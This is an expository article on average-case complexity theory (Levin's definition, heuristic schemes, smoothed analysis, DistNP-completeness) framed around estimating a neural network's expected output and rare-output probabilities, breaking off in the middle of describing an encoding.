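# Average-Case Complexity and the Estimation of Neural Network Behaviour

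## Worst-case hardness, typical instances and the question about neural networks

Average-case complexity theory studies how hard problems are on random inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution. The older and better known worst-case theory rates a problem by its hardest input. Research on the average case began in the 1970s, and Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, trace it to two motives. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on nearly every random instance, since an encryption scheme that attackers can break half the time is useless. People who must solve problems that have no known fast general method also want to know whether the instances they meet are easier than the worst ones.

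The same theory applies to the newer task of estimating how a neural network behaves on average when its input is random, or how often it does something rare. A neural network is a computation with a known description, and whether an efficient algorithm can make these estimates is a question in complexity theory. Stating that question requires a few definitions.

### Problems and polynomial time

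Take a formula in four variables, each of which can be true or false:

(x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂ OR x₄)

The decision problem for such formulas is to determine whether any assignment of truth values makes the whole formula true. Here the answer is yes. The search problem is to find such an assignment, and setting all four variables to true works. The counting problem is to find how many of the 16 assignments work. The first bracket fails on two of them and the second on two others, so the count is 12. Dividing by 16 gives the probability that a uniformly random assignment satisfies the formula, 3/4, which is why counting problems matter so much for averages.

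An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there is a fixed polynomial p such that it halts within p(n) steps on every input of n bits. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes n³ steps handles a 100-bit input in a millisecond, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 40 trillion years. Complexity theorists call polynomial-time algorithms efficient. This convention has the obvious defect of counting an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps as efficient, but it does not depend on the details of the machine, and running one efficient algorithm on the output of another is also efficient. Polynomial time is a worst-case notion because the bound must hold on every input. An algorithm that takes exponential time on one input of each length does not qualify, even if it is fast on all the others.

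### The basic classes

P is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. NP is the class of decision problems whose yes-instances have short, checkable proofs. Formally, a problem is in NP if there are a polynomial-time checker V and a polynomial p such that x is a yes-instance exactly when V accepts (x, w) for some string w of length at most p(|x|). For the formula above, w is a satisfying assignment. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an everyday example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed list of 300 names, but no known method finds such a list significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

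The class coNP is defined like NP, except that the no-instances have the short proofs. For example, the claim "this formula has no satisfying assignment" can be refuted by giving one satisfying assignment, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that would confirm it for every unsatisfiable formula. Claims that something never happens on any input are generally in coNP, including the claim that a given network never produces a certain output.

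#P (read "sharp P") is the class of counting problems that go with NP: given x, how many strings w does the checker accept? Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the count shows at once whether it is zero. It can also be hard where deciding is easy. The permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is the number of ways to match every row with a different column using only entries equal to one. Polynomial-time algorithms can tell whether any such matching exists, but Leslie Valiant proved that computing the number is as hard as any problem in #P, a result that Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Seinosuke Toda later showed that an entire hierarchy of classes built on top of NP reduces to counting.

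The class BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) contains the decision problems that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to coin flips answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The figure 2/3 is arbitrary, because running the algorithm many times and taking the majority answer makes the error exponentially small. BPP is still a worst-case class, because the probability is over the algorithm's coin flips and the bound must hold even for the worst input. Many theorists expect that P = BPP, meaning that coin flips never turn an infeasible decision problem into a feasible one, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, noted that neither P = BPP nor P ≠ NP was among the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026.

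### Circuits, satisfiability and reductions

A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. It takes n bits as input and, in the simplest case, returns one bit. Its size is the number of gates. The circuit satisfiability problem is to decide whether any input makes the output 1. The formula at the start is a special case of a circuit, an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of variables or negated variables. Satisfiability is called SAT for short, and the version with three variables per clause is called 3-SAT.

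A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time function f such that x is a yes-instance of A exactly when f(x) is a yes-instance of B. Any efficient algorithm for B then yields one for A, which computes f(x) and runs the algorithm for B on the result. So if A has no efficient algorithm, then B has none either.

To reduce circuit satisfiability to formula satisfiability, we introduce a new variable g for each gate and add clauses that force g to equal the gate's output. For an AND gate with inputs a and b, three clauses suffice: (NOT g OR a), (NOT g OR b) and (g OR NOT a OR NOT b). OR and NOT gates have similar clauses. A last clause requires the output gate to be true. The resulting formula is only a constant factor larger than the circuit. Its satisfying assignments correspond one to one with the inputs on which the circuit outputs 1, so the reduction preserves the number of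 solutions as well as whether one exists.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. #P-hardness and #P-completeness are defined the same way for counting problems, but with a somewhat more flexible notion of reduction. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-complete, and researchers have since proved the same of tens of thousands of other problems. If any one of these problems has a polynomial-time algorithm, then all of them do, and P = NP.

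Nobody knows which of these is true. On 3 December 2026 Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics, now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He said he believed that P ≠ NP but did not expect to live to see it proved. Two results from that autumn were closely enough related to the question to cause confusion.

In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT on n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. The new algorithm, which Fortnow described on the blog Computational Complexity, decides satisfiability and counts the solutions for formulas with any fixed number of variables per clause. It runs in time about 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)). That exponent grows more slowly than n, but the running time is still far above any polynomial.

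In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result implies that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. However, algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, and Fortnow explains that the result does not imply even the corresponding statement about Boolean circuits. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% on the news.

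### What NP-completeness leaves open

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability fails on some formulas. NP-completeness gives no information about how common those formulas are, and under some distributions they are very rare.

We can trace the reason in detail for random 3-SAT with few clauses per variable. Suppose there are n variables and n independently drawn clauses, each containing three random variables, and each variable in a clause is negated with probability 1/2. A simple algorithm looks for a variable that occurs only without negation, which it sets to true, or only with negation, which it sets to false. This makes every clause containing the variable true and doesn't affect the others, so the algorithm deletes the true clauses and looks for another such variable among those that remain.

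With one clause per variable, each variable occurs three times on average, one and a half times with each sign. The positive and negative counts are almost independent Poisson variables, so the chance that at least one of them is zero is about 1 − (1 − e^(−1.5))², or 40%. The first pass deletes just over half of the clauses. This leaves more variables with only one sign, so later passes delete more clauses until, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, none remain and the formula is solved. The rule works up to about 1.63 clauses per variable. At higher densities it stops with clauses remaining, and random formulas can be much harder.

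This is consistent with the NP-completeness of 3-SAT. A formula that encodes a large circuit has a rigid pattern of clauses, with three for each AND gate, for example, and a random draw practically never produces that pattern. The formulas to which a reduction maps hard instances may therefore have almost no probability under the random distribution.

Experience with practical solvers suggests the same thing, though less precisely. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that algorithms for satisfiability have become so good that people rarely meet an instance they cannot solve unless they go looking for one. But industrial formulas come from no stated distribution, so this observation describes a collection of cases and does not support a theorem. A claim about typical instances is exact only if the distribution is specified.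 Researchers therefore study distributional problems, each of which pairs a computational problem with a probability distribution over its instances. It is difficult to define what it means for an algorithm to be efficient on such a problem.

### A network and its expected output

The networks in question are mostly feedforward networks with rectified linear units. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. A network M with L layers takes a vector x, sets h₀ = x, and computes

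hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, L − 1, and M(x) = W_L h_(L−1) + b_L.

Each Wᵢ is a matrix, each bᵢ is a vector, and ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. The entries of these matrices and vectors are the network's weights (the entries of the bᵢ are also called biases). Training sets the weights, which are then fixed numbers that anyone with access to the network can read. For simplicity, we assume M(x) is a single number.

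Let D be a samplable distribution over inputs, meaning one from which an efficient randomized algorithm can draw. The expected output E[M(x)], for x drawn from D, is then a number determined by the weights and D. For very shallow networks it has a formula. If the coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians and w is a vector of weights, then w·x is Gaussian with standard deviation |w|, and E[ReLU(w·x)] = |w|/√(2π). A network with one hidden layer and no biases has output Σ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x), so its expected output is Σ aⱼ|wⱼ|/√(2π). A computer can evaluate this exactly in about the time it takes to read the weights. The formula fails for networks with a second hidden layer, because the units in that layer receive sums of rectified values, which are not Gaussian and depend on one another in complicated ways. Computing the expected output exactly is #P-hard for general networks.

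The probability of a rare output, such as M(x) exceeding a threshold t, is also an expected value. The function being averaged equals 1 when M(x) > t and 0 otherwise, and two additional ReLU units can approximate it. The approximation [ReLU(M(x) − t + δ) − ReLU(M(x) − t)]/δ is 0 when M(x) is below t − δ, 1 when M(x) is above t, and linear in between. For small δ, the probability is therefore close to the expected output of a slightly larger network, provided that M(x) seldom lands between t − δ and t.

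The obvious way to estimate either number is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. This works well for a moderate average. But if an event has probability one in a hundred million, a million runs have only about a 1% chance of producing it even once, and if it didn't occur, we could not tell whether it was rare or never happens. The question is therefore when an efficient algorithm can compute E[M(x)], or the probability of a rare output, to a useful accuracy, and whether reading the weights makes this possible in cases where running the network is not enough.

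### Two averages

Two different averages enter into this question, and they are easy to confuse.

The average over inputs describes a single network. An example is the mean of some numerical output when a trained language model, with its weights fixed, runs on random prompts. The average over networks describes how well an estimation method performs across many networks. For instance, we could repeatedly draw a network's weights from a Gaussian distribution, use the method to estimate that network's expected output, and average the errors.

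The same two levels of averaging apply to formulas. The two-clause formula at the start is true on 3/4 of its assignments, which is an average over inputs. A method might ignore the formula it receives and always return (7/8)² = 49/64, because a random three-variable clause is false with probability 1/8. The method's answer for this formula is off by 1/64. Its mean error over all random two-clause formulas is an average over formulas, which corresponds to an average over networks.

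In the estimation problem, the instance is the network. The random input x is part of the quantity to estimate, so it does not make this an average-case problem in the sense of complexity theory. Computing E[M(x)] exactly is #P-hard, and this is a worst-case result even though E[M(x)] is a mean. It implies that, unless #P problems are easy, no efficient algorithm can compute E[M(x)] exactly for every network, including networks built to encode hard counting problems. The task becomes a distributional problem only when the weights are given a distribution. A method may then succeed on nearly all networks with random weights and still fail on a trained one, much as the deletion rule solves sparse random formulas but makes no progress on many formulas that encode circuits.

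## What "efficient on average" means

Polynomial time describes how running time grows with input length, so a distributional problem needs a distribution for every length. These are usually given as an ensemble, a sequence D₁, D₂, … in which Dₙ is a distribution over instances of size n. The uniform ensemble, for example, gives every n-bit string probability 2⁻ⁿ. Leonid Levin, who founded the general theory in 1984, instead used a single distribution over strings of all lengths. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) showed that almost the same algorithms count as efficient on average under either choice.

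### Computable and samplable distributions

An ensemble is samplable if some randomized algorithm, given n, halts within a polynomial number of steps and outputs each string x with probability exactly Dₙ(x). An ensemble is computable if some polynomial-time algorithm, given n and x, returns the total probability of all strings up to and including x in alphabetical order. Subtracting the total for the preceding string gives the probability of x.

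Every computable ensemble is samplable. The sampler draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and uses binary search to find the first string whose cumulative probability exceeds r. The converse is probably false. Consider a sampler that draws a random formula and a random assignment, then outputs the formula and a bit recording whether the assignment satisfies it. The probability of outputting a given formula with the bit 1 is the probability of the formula times the fraction of assignments that satisfy it. Computing that probability would make it possible to count satisfying assignments, which is a #P-complete problem. Bogdanov and Trevisan state that the two classes coincide if and only if polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem in #P.

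Samplable ensembles are the more natural class, since some efficient process presumably generates any instance that people need to solve. Trained neural networks are an example. Training runs an algorithm on random initial weights, so it samples from a distribution over networks. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the probability that training produces a particular set of weights.

The theory cannot allow every distribution, because under some of them the average case is as hard as the worst case. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, written so that its end is recognizable, and give each n-bit string a probability proportional to 2^(−K(x)). Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm for some decidable problem errs with probability at most 1/n³ under this distribution. If it errs on any n-bit string, let x be the first. A program can find x by trying the n-bit strings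 in order and comparing the algorithm's answer with the correct one. This program consists of fixed code and the number n, so K(x) is at most about log n + 2 log log n. The probability of x is then at least a constant over n(log n)², which exceeds 1/n³ for large n, a contradiction. The algorithm therefore errs on only finitely many inputs, and the problem is in P. Bogdanov and Trevisan credit this theorem to Levin and the short proof to Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. No efficient algorithm samples from this distribution, so restricting the theory to samplable ensembles excludes it.

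### Why expected running time is a bad measure

The obvious definition would call an algorithm efficient on average if its expected running time on Dₙ is at most a polynomial in n. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on every n-bit string except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the uniform distribution its expected running time is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)·n + 2⁻ⁿ·2ⁿ < n + 1.

Now suppose we move the algorithm to a machine that squares every running time, as can happen when a Turing machine with one tape simulates a machine with two. The expected running time becomes

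(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)·n² + 2⁻ⁿ·4ⁿ > 2ⁿ.

The method and the single hard input are the same, but the expected time has grown from linear to exponential. Worst-case polynomial time does not have this defect, because the square of a polynomial is also a polynomial.

The same problem arises when one algorithm calls another. Goldreich's *Notes on Levin's Theory of Average-Case Complexity* gives an example in which the first algorithm takes 2^(n/2) steps on 2^(n/2) of the n-bit inputs and n² steps on the rest, so its expected time is about n² + 1. In a run of t steps, it calls a second algorithm once, on an input of length √t. If the second algorithm takes cubic time, the call takes t^(3/2) steps. On the hard inputs this is 2^(3n/4) steps, and multiplying by their probability of 2^(−n/2) gives a contribution of 2^(n/4) to the mean. The combination therefore takes exponential expected time, even though the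 first algorithm has polynomial expected time and the second has polynomial worst-case time.

The median running time survives both changes, but it is too lenient. An algorithm that takes n² steps on two thirds of its inputs and 2ⁿ steps on the other third has a polynomial median, and few people would call it efficient on typical inputs. The 99th percentile would be stricter, but any such cutoff is arbitrary.

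### Levin's definition

Levin's repair is to average a small power of the running time. Let t(x) be the running time on input x. An algorithm runs in average polynomial time on an ensemble if there is a constant d > 0 such that

E[t(x)^d] = O(n), for x drawn from Dₙ.

In the example above, d = 1 works for the original algorithm, whose mean running time is below n + 1. After the running time is squared, d = 1/2 works, because the square root of t² is t. In general, if d works for t, then d/c works for t^c, so an algorithm in the class stays in it after any polynomial slowdown.

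Goldreich shows that Levin's definition is about as close to the worst-case definition as the naive one is. Worst-case polynomial time means that t(x) ≤ n^c for every x. Taking expectations of both sides gives the naive definition. Taking the c-th root of both sides first gives t(x)^(1/c) ≤ n, and then taking expectations gives Levin's definition.

An equivalent condition is a bound on the tail of the running time. There must be a constant ε > 0 and a polynomial p such that, for every n and every T,

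Pr[t(x) ≥ T] ≤ p(n)/T^ε.

Levin's condition implies the tail bound by Markov's inequality, since Pr[t^d ≥ T^d] is at most E[t^d]/T^d. For the other direction, suppose the tail bound holds with p(n) = n^c, and let d = ε/(c + 2). Up to an additive constant, E[t^d] is at most the sum of Pr[t^d ≥ s] over s = 1, 2, 3, …. The first n terms total at most n. Each later term is at most n^c/s^(c+2), which is below 1/s², so together they add at most a constant.

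The tail bound allows an algorithm to take exponential time, but only on an exponentially small fraction of inputs. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on a 2^(−√n) fraction of inputs does not qualify, because 2^(−√n) is larger than p(n)/2^(εn) for large n, whatever ε and p are. Nobody would meet such an input by chance, but Impagliazzo justifies the strict bound by imagining a contest between someone who poses problems and someone who solves them. A poser who draws instances at random needs about T^ε/p(n) draws to find one that takes the solver T steps, so the poser's work is polynomially related to the solver's. If the tail were heavier, the poser could sometimes find instances that take vastly longer to solve than to find.

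### Errorless heuristics with an adjustable failure rate

In practice we stop a computation that runs too long, and the inputs on which this happens are failures. This suggests a third version of the definition. An errorless heuristic scheme is an algorithm that receives an instance x, the size n and a number δ > 0, and meets three conditions:

- it outputs either the correct answer or "don't know", and is never wrong;
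- it runs in time polynomial in n/δ;
- it outputs "don't know" with probability at most δ when x comes from Dₙ.

A distributional problem has such a scheme exactly when it has an algorithm that runs in average polynomial time. To build the scheme from an algorithm that satisfies the tail bound, we run the algorithm for (p(n)/δ)^(1/ε) steps and output "don't know" if it has not finished. By the tail bound, this happens with probability at most δ.

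In the other direction, we run the scheme on an input x with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, and so on until it answers. It must eventually answer, because once δ is smaller than the probability of x, a "don't know" on x alone would exceed the permitted failure rate. After k rounds, at most a 2^(−k) fraction of inputs remain unanswered, and those rounds take time polynomial in 2^k·n. The fraction of inputs that need more than T steps therefore shrinks like a power of 1/T, as the tail bound requires. AvgP is the class of distributional problems that have an errorless heuristic scheme, or equivalently an algorithm that runs in average polynomial time.

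The requirement that one algorithm work for every δ matters. For example, we can alter an undecidable problem so that the answer is "no" on every string that does not begin with 2 log₂ n zeros. Under the uniform distribution, only a 1/n² fraction of strings begin that way. An algorithm that outputs "don't know" on those strings and "no" on all others is an errorless heuristic with failure rate 1/n², even though no algorithm can solve the problem. No scheme exists for this problem, because for δ below 2⁻ⁿ it would have to answer correctly on every input.

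Impagliazzo shows that the difference disappears for NP as a whole. Suppose every NP problem with a samplable ensemble has an errorless heuristic with failure rate 1/n². To solve instances of size n with failure rate δ, choose N at least as large as both n and 1/δ, and define a new ensemble that picks a size at random from 1 to N and then draws an instance of that size. Size n has probability 1/N, so a heuristic that fails on a 1/N² fraction overall fails on at most a 1/N fraction of the instances of size n, which is at most δ.

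Randomized algorithms need a more careful definition because they can fail through an unlucky input or unlucky coin flips. Bogdanov and Trevisan require that on every input the probability of a wrong answer, over the coin flips alone, is at most 1/4. On all but a δ fraction of inputs, the probability of "don't know" must also be below 1/4. Running the algorithm many times then makes failure from the coin flips unlikely. If more than a third of the runs return "don't know", the final output is "don't know". Otherwise, it is the majority among the remaining answers. The resulting class, AvgBPP, is still the standard one. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* to state what it means for a whole family of problems to be easy on average.

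### Error-prone heuristics, and the value of "don't know"

An error-prone heuristic scheme has the same time bound, but it may give wrong answers with probability up to δ without indicating which ones are wrong. HeurP is the class of distributional problems that have such a scheme. It contains AvgP, because replacing every "don't know" with an arbitrary answer turns an errorless scheme into an error-prone one.

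Random graphs show how much weaker the second guarantee can be. If each pair of n vertices is joined with probability 1/2, the largest clique, meaning the largest set of vertices that are all joined to one another, almost always has about 2 log₂ n vertices. For any k well above that, an algorithm that has to decide whether the graph contains a clique of size k can answer "no" without reading the graph and be right nearly every time. This algorithm is a valid error-prone heuristic, but it is useless to someone who wants to know whether a particular graph contains a large clique.

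For k above 10√n there is also an efficient errorless heuristic, described in University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 11* (2023). Write the graph as a symmetric matrix A with a 1 for each edge, a −1 for each missing edge and 1s on the diagonal. If the graph has a clique of size k, let v be the vector with 1s at the clique's vertices and 0s elsewhere. Then vᵀAv = k² = k·|v|², so A has an eigenvalue of at least k. But the eigenvalues of such a random matrix almost always lie between −10√n and 10√n. The algorithm computes the eigenvalues of A, outputs "no" if they all lie in that range, and otherwise outputs "don't know".

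Each "no" from the eigenvalue test is a proof about the given graph, however that graph was chosen. The distribution affects only how often the test answers "don't know". The error-prone heuristic's guarantee holds only when graphs are drawn from the specified distribution. A bound on an estimator's mean error over random networks is a guarantee of this weaker kind, because it does not identify the networks on which the estimate is bad.

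Errorless heuristics are also harder to find. For k between 1.01 log₂ n and 1.99 log₂ n, almost every random graph has a clique of size k, so a heuristic that always answers "yes" is nearly always right. But according to the Ottawa lecture, no efficient errorless heuristic is known for this range.

Impagliazzo asked in 1995 whether the two notions nevertheless coincide for NP as a whole, meaning that if every NP problem with a samplable ensemble had an error-prone scheme, every one would also have an errorless scheme. The question is still open. *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity* (Hirahara and Santhanam, 2022) connected it to instance checkers. An instance checker for a problem is an efficient randomized algorithm that can consult a program that is supposed to solve the problem. If the program is correct, the checker outputs the right answer with high probability. If the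 program has any fault, the checker may output "don't know", but it still rarely outputs a wrong answer.

An error-prone heuristic can serve as the program that such a checker tests. The checker queries it only polynomially many times, so if the heuristic is accurate enough on the distribution of those queries, its outputs are usually all correct and the checker gives an answer. If some outputs are wrong, the checker's guarantee prevents a wrong answer. Hirahara and Santhanam proved that, for NP-complete problems, a suitable average-case version of a checker exists if and only if a reduction of a certain restricted type converts error-prone heuristics into errorless ones. Nobody has constructed such a checker for an NP-complete problem.

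They also proved the two notions equivalent for some smaller classes, such as the class of problems in which every yes-instance and every no-instance has exactly one short proof. An algorithm that searches for the proof can check whatever it finds and output "don't know" if the check fails, which removes the errors. In NP this works only for yes-instances, because no-instances have no known short proofs.

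There is evidence that an equivalence for NP would be hard to prove. *Finding Errorless Pessiland in Error-Prone Heuristica* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2022) constructs an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine available to every algorithm, relative to which NP is easy for error-prone heuristics and hard for errorless ones. Many standard proof techniques work equally well with any oracle, so they cannot establish the equivalence.

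*Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP* (Liu and Pass, 2023) shows most clearly why it matters whether a heuristic may be wrong. It studies the problem of deciding whether a string has a short and fast description, measured by the length of a program that outputs the string plus the logarithm of the program's running time. This problem is hard for efficient errorless heuristics if and only if EXP ≠ BPP, meaning that some problem solvable in exponential time has no efficient randomized algorithm. It is hard for efficient error-prone heuristics if and only if one-way functions exist, at least in a form that is hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs, and most of cryptography depends on them. Both equivalences permit only a very small failure rate, and they differ only in whether the heuristic may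 be wrong.

### Typical-case complexity

Levin's definition still depends on how long an algorithm runs on its rare bad inputs. Goldreich, in *Average Case Complexity, Revisited*, argues that if the aim is to ignore rare cases, we should ignore them completely. He calls a distributional problem feasible if some algorithm, for some fixed polynomial p, has only a negligible probability of erring or taking more than p(n) steps. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial q, it is smaller than 1/q(n) once n is large enough.

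This guarantees that someone who draws polynomially many instances will almost certainly see no failures. The algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on a 2^(−√n) fraction of inputs, which Levin's definition excludes, qualifies if it takes polynomial time on the rest. Conversely, some algorithms that meet Levin's definition don't qualify. For example, an algorithm might take n·2^j steps on inputs that begin with exactly j zeros. The fraction of inputs that need at least T steps is about n/T, so the algorithm runs in average polynomial time. But about a 1/n² fraction of inputs take n³ steps or more, about a 1/n⁹ fraction take n¹⁰ or more, and no single polynomial bounds the running time on all but a negligible fraction.

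Goldreich's definition is also of the error-prone kind. His example is deciding whether a random graph is 3-colourable, meaning that its vertices can be coloured with three colours so that joined vertices differ. The definition accepts an algorithm that always answers "no", because it is wrong with exponentially small probability. An errorless algorithm is also easy to find for this problem. It searches for four vertices that are all joined to one another, and so need four colours, in about n⁴ steps. It answers "no" if it finds them, as it almost always does in a random graph, and "don't know" otherwise.

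### Generic-case complexity

*Generic-case complexity, decision problems in group theory and random walks* (Kapovich, Myasnikov and colleagues, 2002) developed a related notion for problems about infinite groups. A set of strings is generic if the fraction of strings of length at most n that belong to it tends to 1 as n grows, and strongly generic if this fraction converges exponentially fast. An algorithm solves a problem in generic polynomial time if it never gives a wrong answer and halts in polynomial time on every input in some generic set. It may run forever on other inputs.

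The definition therefore applies even to undecidable problems, for which Levin's definition is useless. The word problem for a group is to decide whether a given product of generators and their inverses equals the identity. For some groups with finitely many generators and defining equations, no algorithm solves it on all inputs.

Suppose, however, that such a group G has an infinite quotient, a simplified version of G in which some distinct elements become equal, and that the quotient's word problem is easy. An algorithm can translate the input word into the quotient and check whether it equals the identity there. If it doesn't, the word can't equal the identity in G either, so the algorithm correctly answers "no". Otherwise, the algorithm does not answer. A random word traces a random walk through the quotient, and because the quotient is infinite, the probability that the walk ends where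 it began tends to zero as the word gets longer.

Generic-case complexity thus guarantees that every answer is correct and that failures become rare, but not how quickly they become rare. A failure rate of 1/log n is enough for a generic set, though not for a strongly generic one. The hard inputs may also be exactly the ones of interest. In this example the algorithm never answers "yes", so it fails on every word that equals the identity in G.

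### Smoothed analysis

All the notions so far depend on a fixed distribution, which may not resemble the instances that arise in practice. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed letting an adversary choose the input and then adding a little random noise to it. For an algorithm whose input x is a list of n real numbers, the three measures are:

- worst case: the maximum of t(x) over all x;
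- average case: E[t(x)], for x drawn from a stated distribution;
- smoothed: the maximum over all x of E[t(x + σ|x|g)], where g is a vector of independent standard Gaussians.

The number σ sets the size of the noise relative to the input. As σ approaches zero, the smoothed measure approaches the worst case. When σ is large enough for the noise to swamp the input, the measure becomes an average over random inputs. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if this measure is at most a polynomial in n and 1/σ. In a shorter paper with the same title, Spielman and Teng describe smoothed complexity as the highest peak that remains when a plot of the running time is blurred with a small Gaussian.

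A good average-case bound does not imply a good smoothed one. The noise keeps the input within a distance of about σ√n of the adversary's choice, and for small σ this region holds an exponentially small share of the probability in an average-case analysis. An algorithm could be slow throughout the region without changing its overall average much. A smoothed bound rules this out because it holds around every point. For a method that estimates neural network behaviour, a smoothed bound would cover any trained network after a small random change to its weights, unlike a bound for networks with purely random weights.

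Spielman and Teng developed the idea to explain the simplex method for linear programming, the problem of maximizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The inequalities define a region with flat sides, and the method walks from corner to corner of that region to improve the function's value. For almost every deterministic rule for choosing the next corner, researchers have found linear programs on which the walk takes exponentially many steps, yet the method is fast in practice. Earlier researchers had proved that it takes polynomial expected time on various random linear programs, but real ones look little like those.

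Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the method has polynomial smoothed complexity. Their bound was about σ⁻³⁰·d⁵⁵·n⁸⁶ steps, where d is now the number of variables and n the number of inequalities. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) reduces it to about σ^(−1/2)·d^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4) and proves that no version of the method can have a substantially better dependence on σ.

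Even this bound does not fully explain the method's speed. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) argues that the programs in smoothed analysis differ from practical ones in several important ways. For example, most coefficients in a large practical program are exactly zero, but smoothed analysis adds Gaussian noise to every coefficient, which makes them all nonzero.

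## Complete problems for the average case

DistNP is the class of distributional problems that pair a decision problem in NP with a computable ensemble. An average-case version of the P versus NP question is whether every problem in DistNP has an errorless heuristic scheme. Bogdanov and Trevisan, and also Goldreich, expect that some do not. But proving this would also prove P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, every problem in NP can be solved efficiently on every input.

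Levin's *Average Case Complete Problems* took the approach that had worked for NP in the 1970s. In two pages, it defined reductions between distributional problems and exhibited a problem in DistNP to which every other problem in DistNP reduces. Such a problem is called DistNP-complete, and if it is easy on average, then so is all of DistNP.

### Reductions and domination

A worst-case reduction can turn typical instances of one problem into very rare instances of another. Let L be satisfiability, with formulas written as n-bit strings, and let L′ contain the 2n-bit strings consisting of n zeros followed by a satisfiable formula. Putting n zeros in front of a formula is a worst-case reduction from L to L′.

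Under the uniform distribution, however, L′ is easy on average. An algorithm can answer "no" if the first n bits are not all zero, and try every assignment if they are. It takes about 2ⁿ steps on only a 2⁻ⁿ fraction of inputs, so it runs in average polynomial time. This doesn't show that L is easy on average, because the reduction maps every instance of L to one of the slow inputs.

Levin's definition excludes such reductions. A polynomial-time function f reduces (L, D) to (L′, D′) if it meets two conditions:

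- x is a yes-instance of L exactly when f(x) is a yes-instance of L′;
- there are polynomials p and m such that, for every n and every y, Pr[f(x) = y] ≤ p(n)·D′ₘ₍ₙ₎(y), where x comes from Dₙ.

The second condition is domination, which allows a factor that grows polynomially in n. In the example with zeros, f produces each string in its range with probability 2⁻ⁿ, while the uniform distribution gives that string probability 2^(−2n). The ratio is 2ⁿ, so domination fails.

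When domination holds, easiness carries over from L′ to L. Suppose L′ has an errorless heuristic scheme. To solve x with failure rate δ, we compute f(x) and run the scheme on it with failure rate δ/p(n). Let B be the set of instances on which the scheme then answers "don't know". The probability that f(x) lands in B is

Σ Pr[f(x) = y] ≤ p(n)·Σ D′(y) ≤ p(n)·δ/p(n) = δ,

where both sums run over all y in B. The argument uses only the fact that failures have low probability under D′, so it applies to error-prone heuristics as well.

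Domination limits the distributions in only one direction, so D′ may put most of its probability on instances that f never produces. Levin and Venkatesan point out in *An Average Case NP-complete Graph Coloring Problem* that a complete problem must have many easy instances, because both easy and hard problems reduce to it.

### Bounded halting

An instance of bounded halting consists of a nondeterministic machine M, an input x and a time limit t. The question is whether M accepts x within t steps. A nondeterministic machine can guess bits as it runs, and it accepts x if some sequence of guesses makes it accept. The guesses correspond to the short proof in the definition of NP. The instance includes t as a string of t ones, written 1ᵗ, so that simulating t steps takes time polynomial in the length of the instance.

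This problem is NP-complete. Every problem L in NP has a nondeterministic machine M_L that decides it within q(n) steps for some polynomial q, so the reduction from L maps x to the triple (M_L, x, 1^q(n)).

For the average case we also need a distribution over triples. Goldreich uses a nearly uniform one, in which he fixes the total length N, divides it at random among the three parts, and fills in M and x with coin flips. There are about N²/2 ways to divide the length, so a triple has probability about 2^(−|M|−|x|)·2/N².

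If x is uniformly random, the simple reduction satisfies domination. The machine M_L is the same for every x, so the triple's probability is 2⁻ⁿ up to a constant and a polynomial factor. But suppose Dₙ draws n/2 random bits and appends n/2 zeros. Each possible x has probability 2^(−n/2), but its triple still has probability of only about 2⁻ⁿ. A heuristic for bounded halting could fail on every triple whose input ends in n/2 zeros and still have a tiny overall failure rate.

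In this example, we can repair the reduction by deleting the zeros and replacing M_L with a machine that first puts them back. The triple then contains only n/2 input bits, and its probability rises to about 2^(−n/2). Goldreich credits Yuri Gurevich with a proof that extends this idea to every computable ensemble by compressing each x to about log₂(1/D(x)) bits, so that likely strings become short.

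### The encoding

Let F(x) be the total probability of all n-bit strings up to and including x in alphabetical order, and let x⁻ be the string just before x. The interval from F(x⁻) to F(x) has length D(x), and the intervals of different strings do not overlap. Any number inside the interval therefore identifies x, and a long interval contains a number with a short binary expansion. The codeword C(x) depends on how likely x is:

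- if D(x) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, then C(x) is a 0 followed by x itself;
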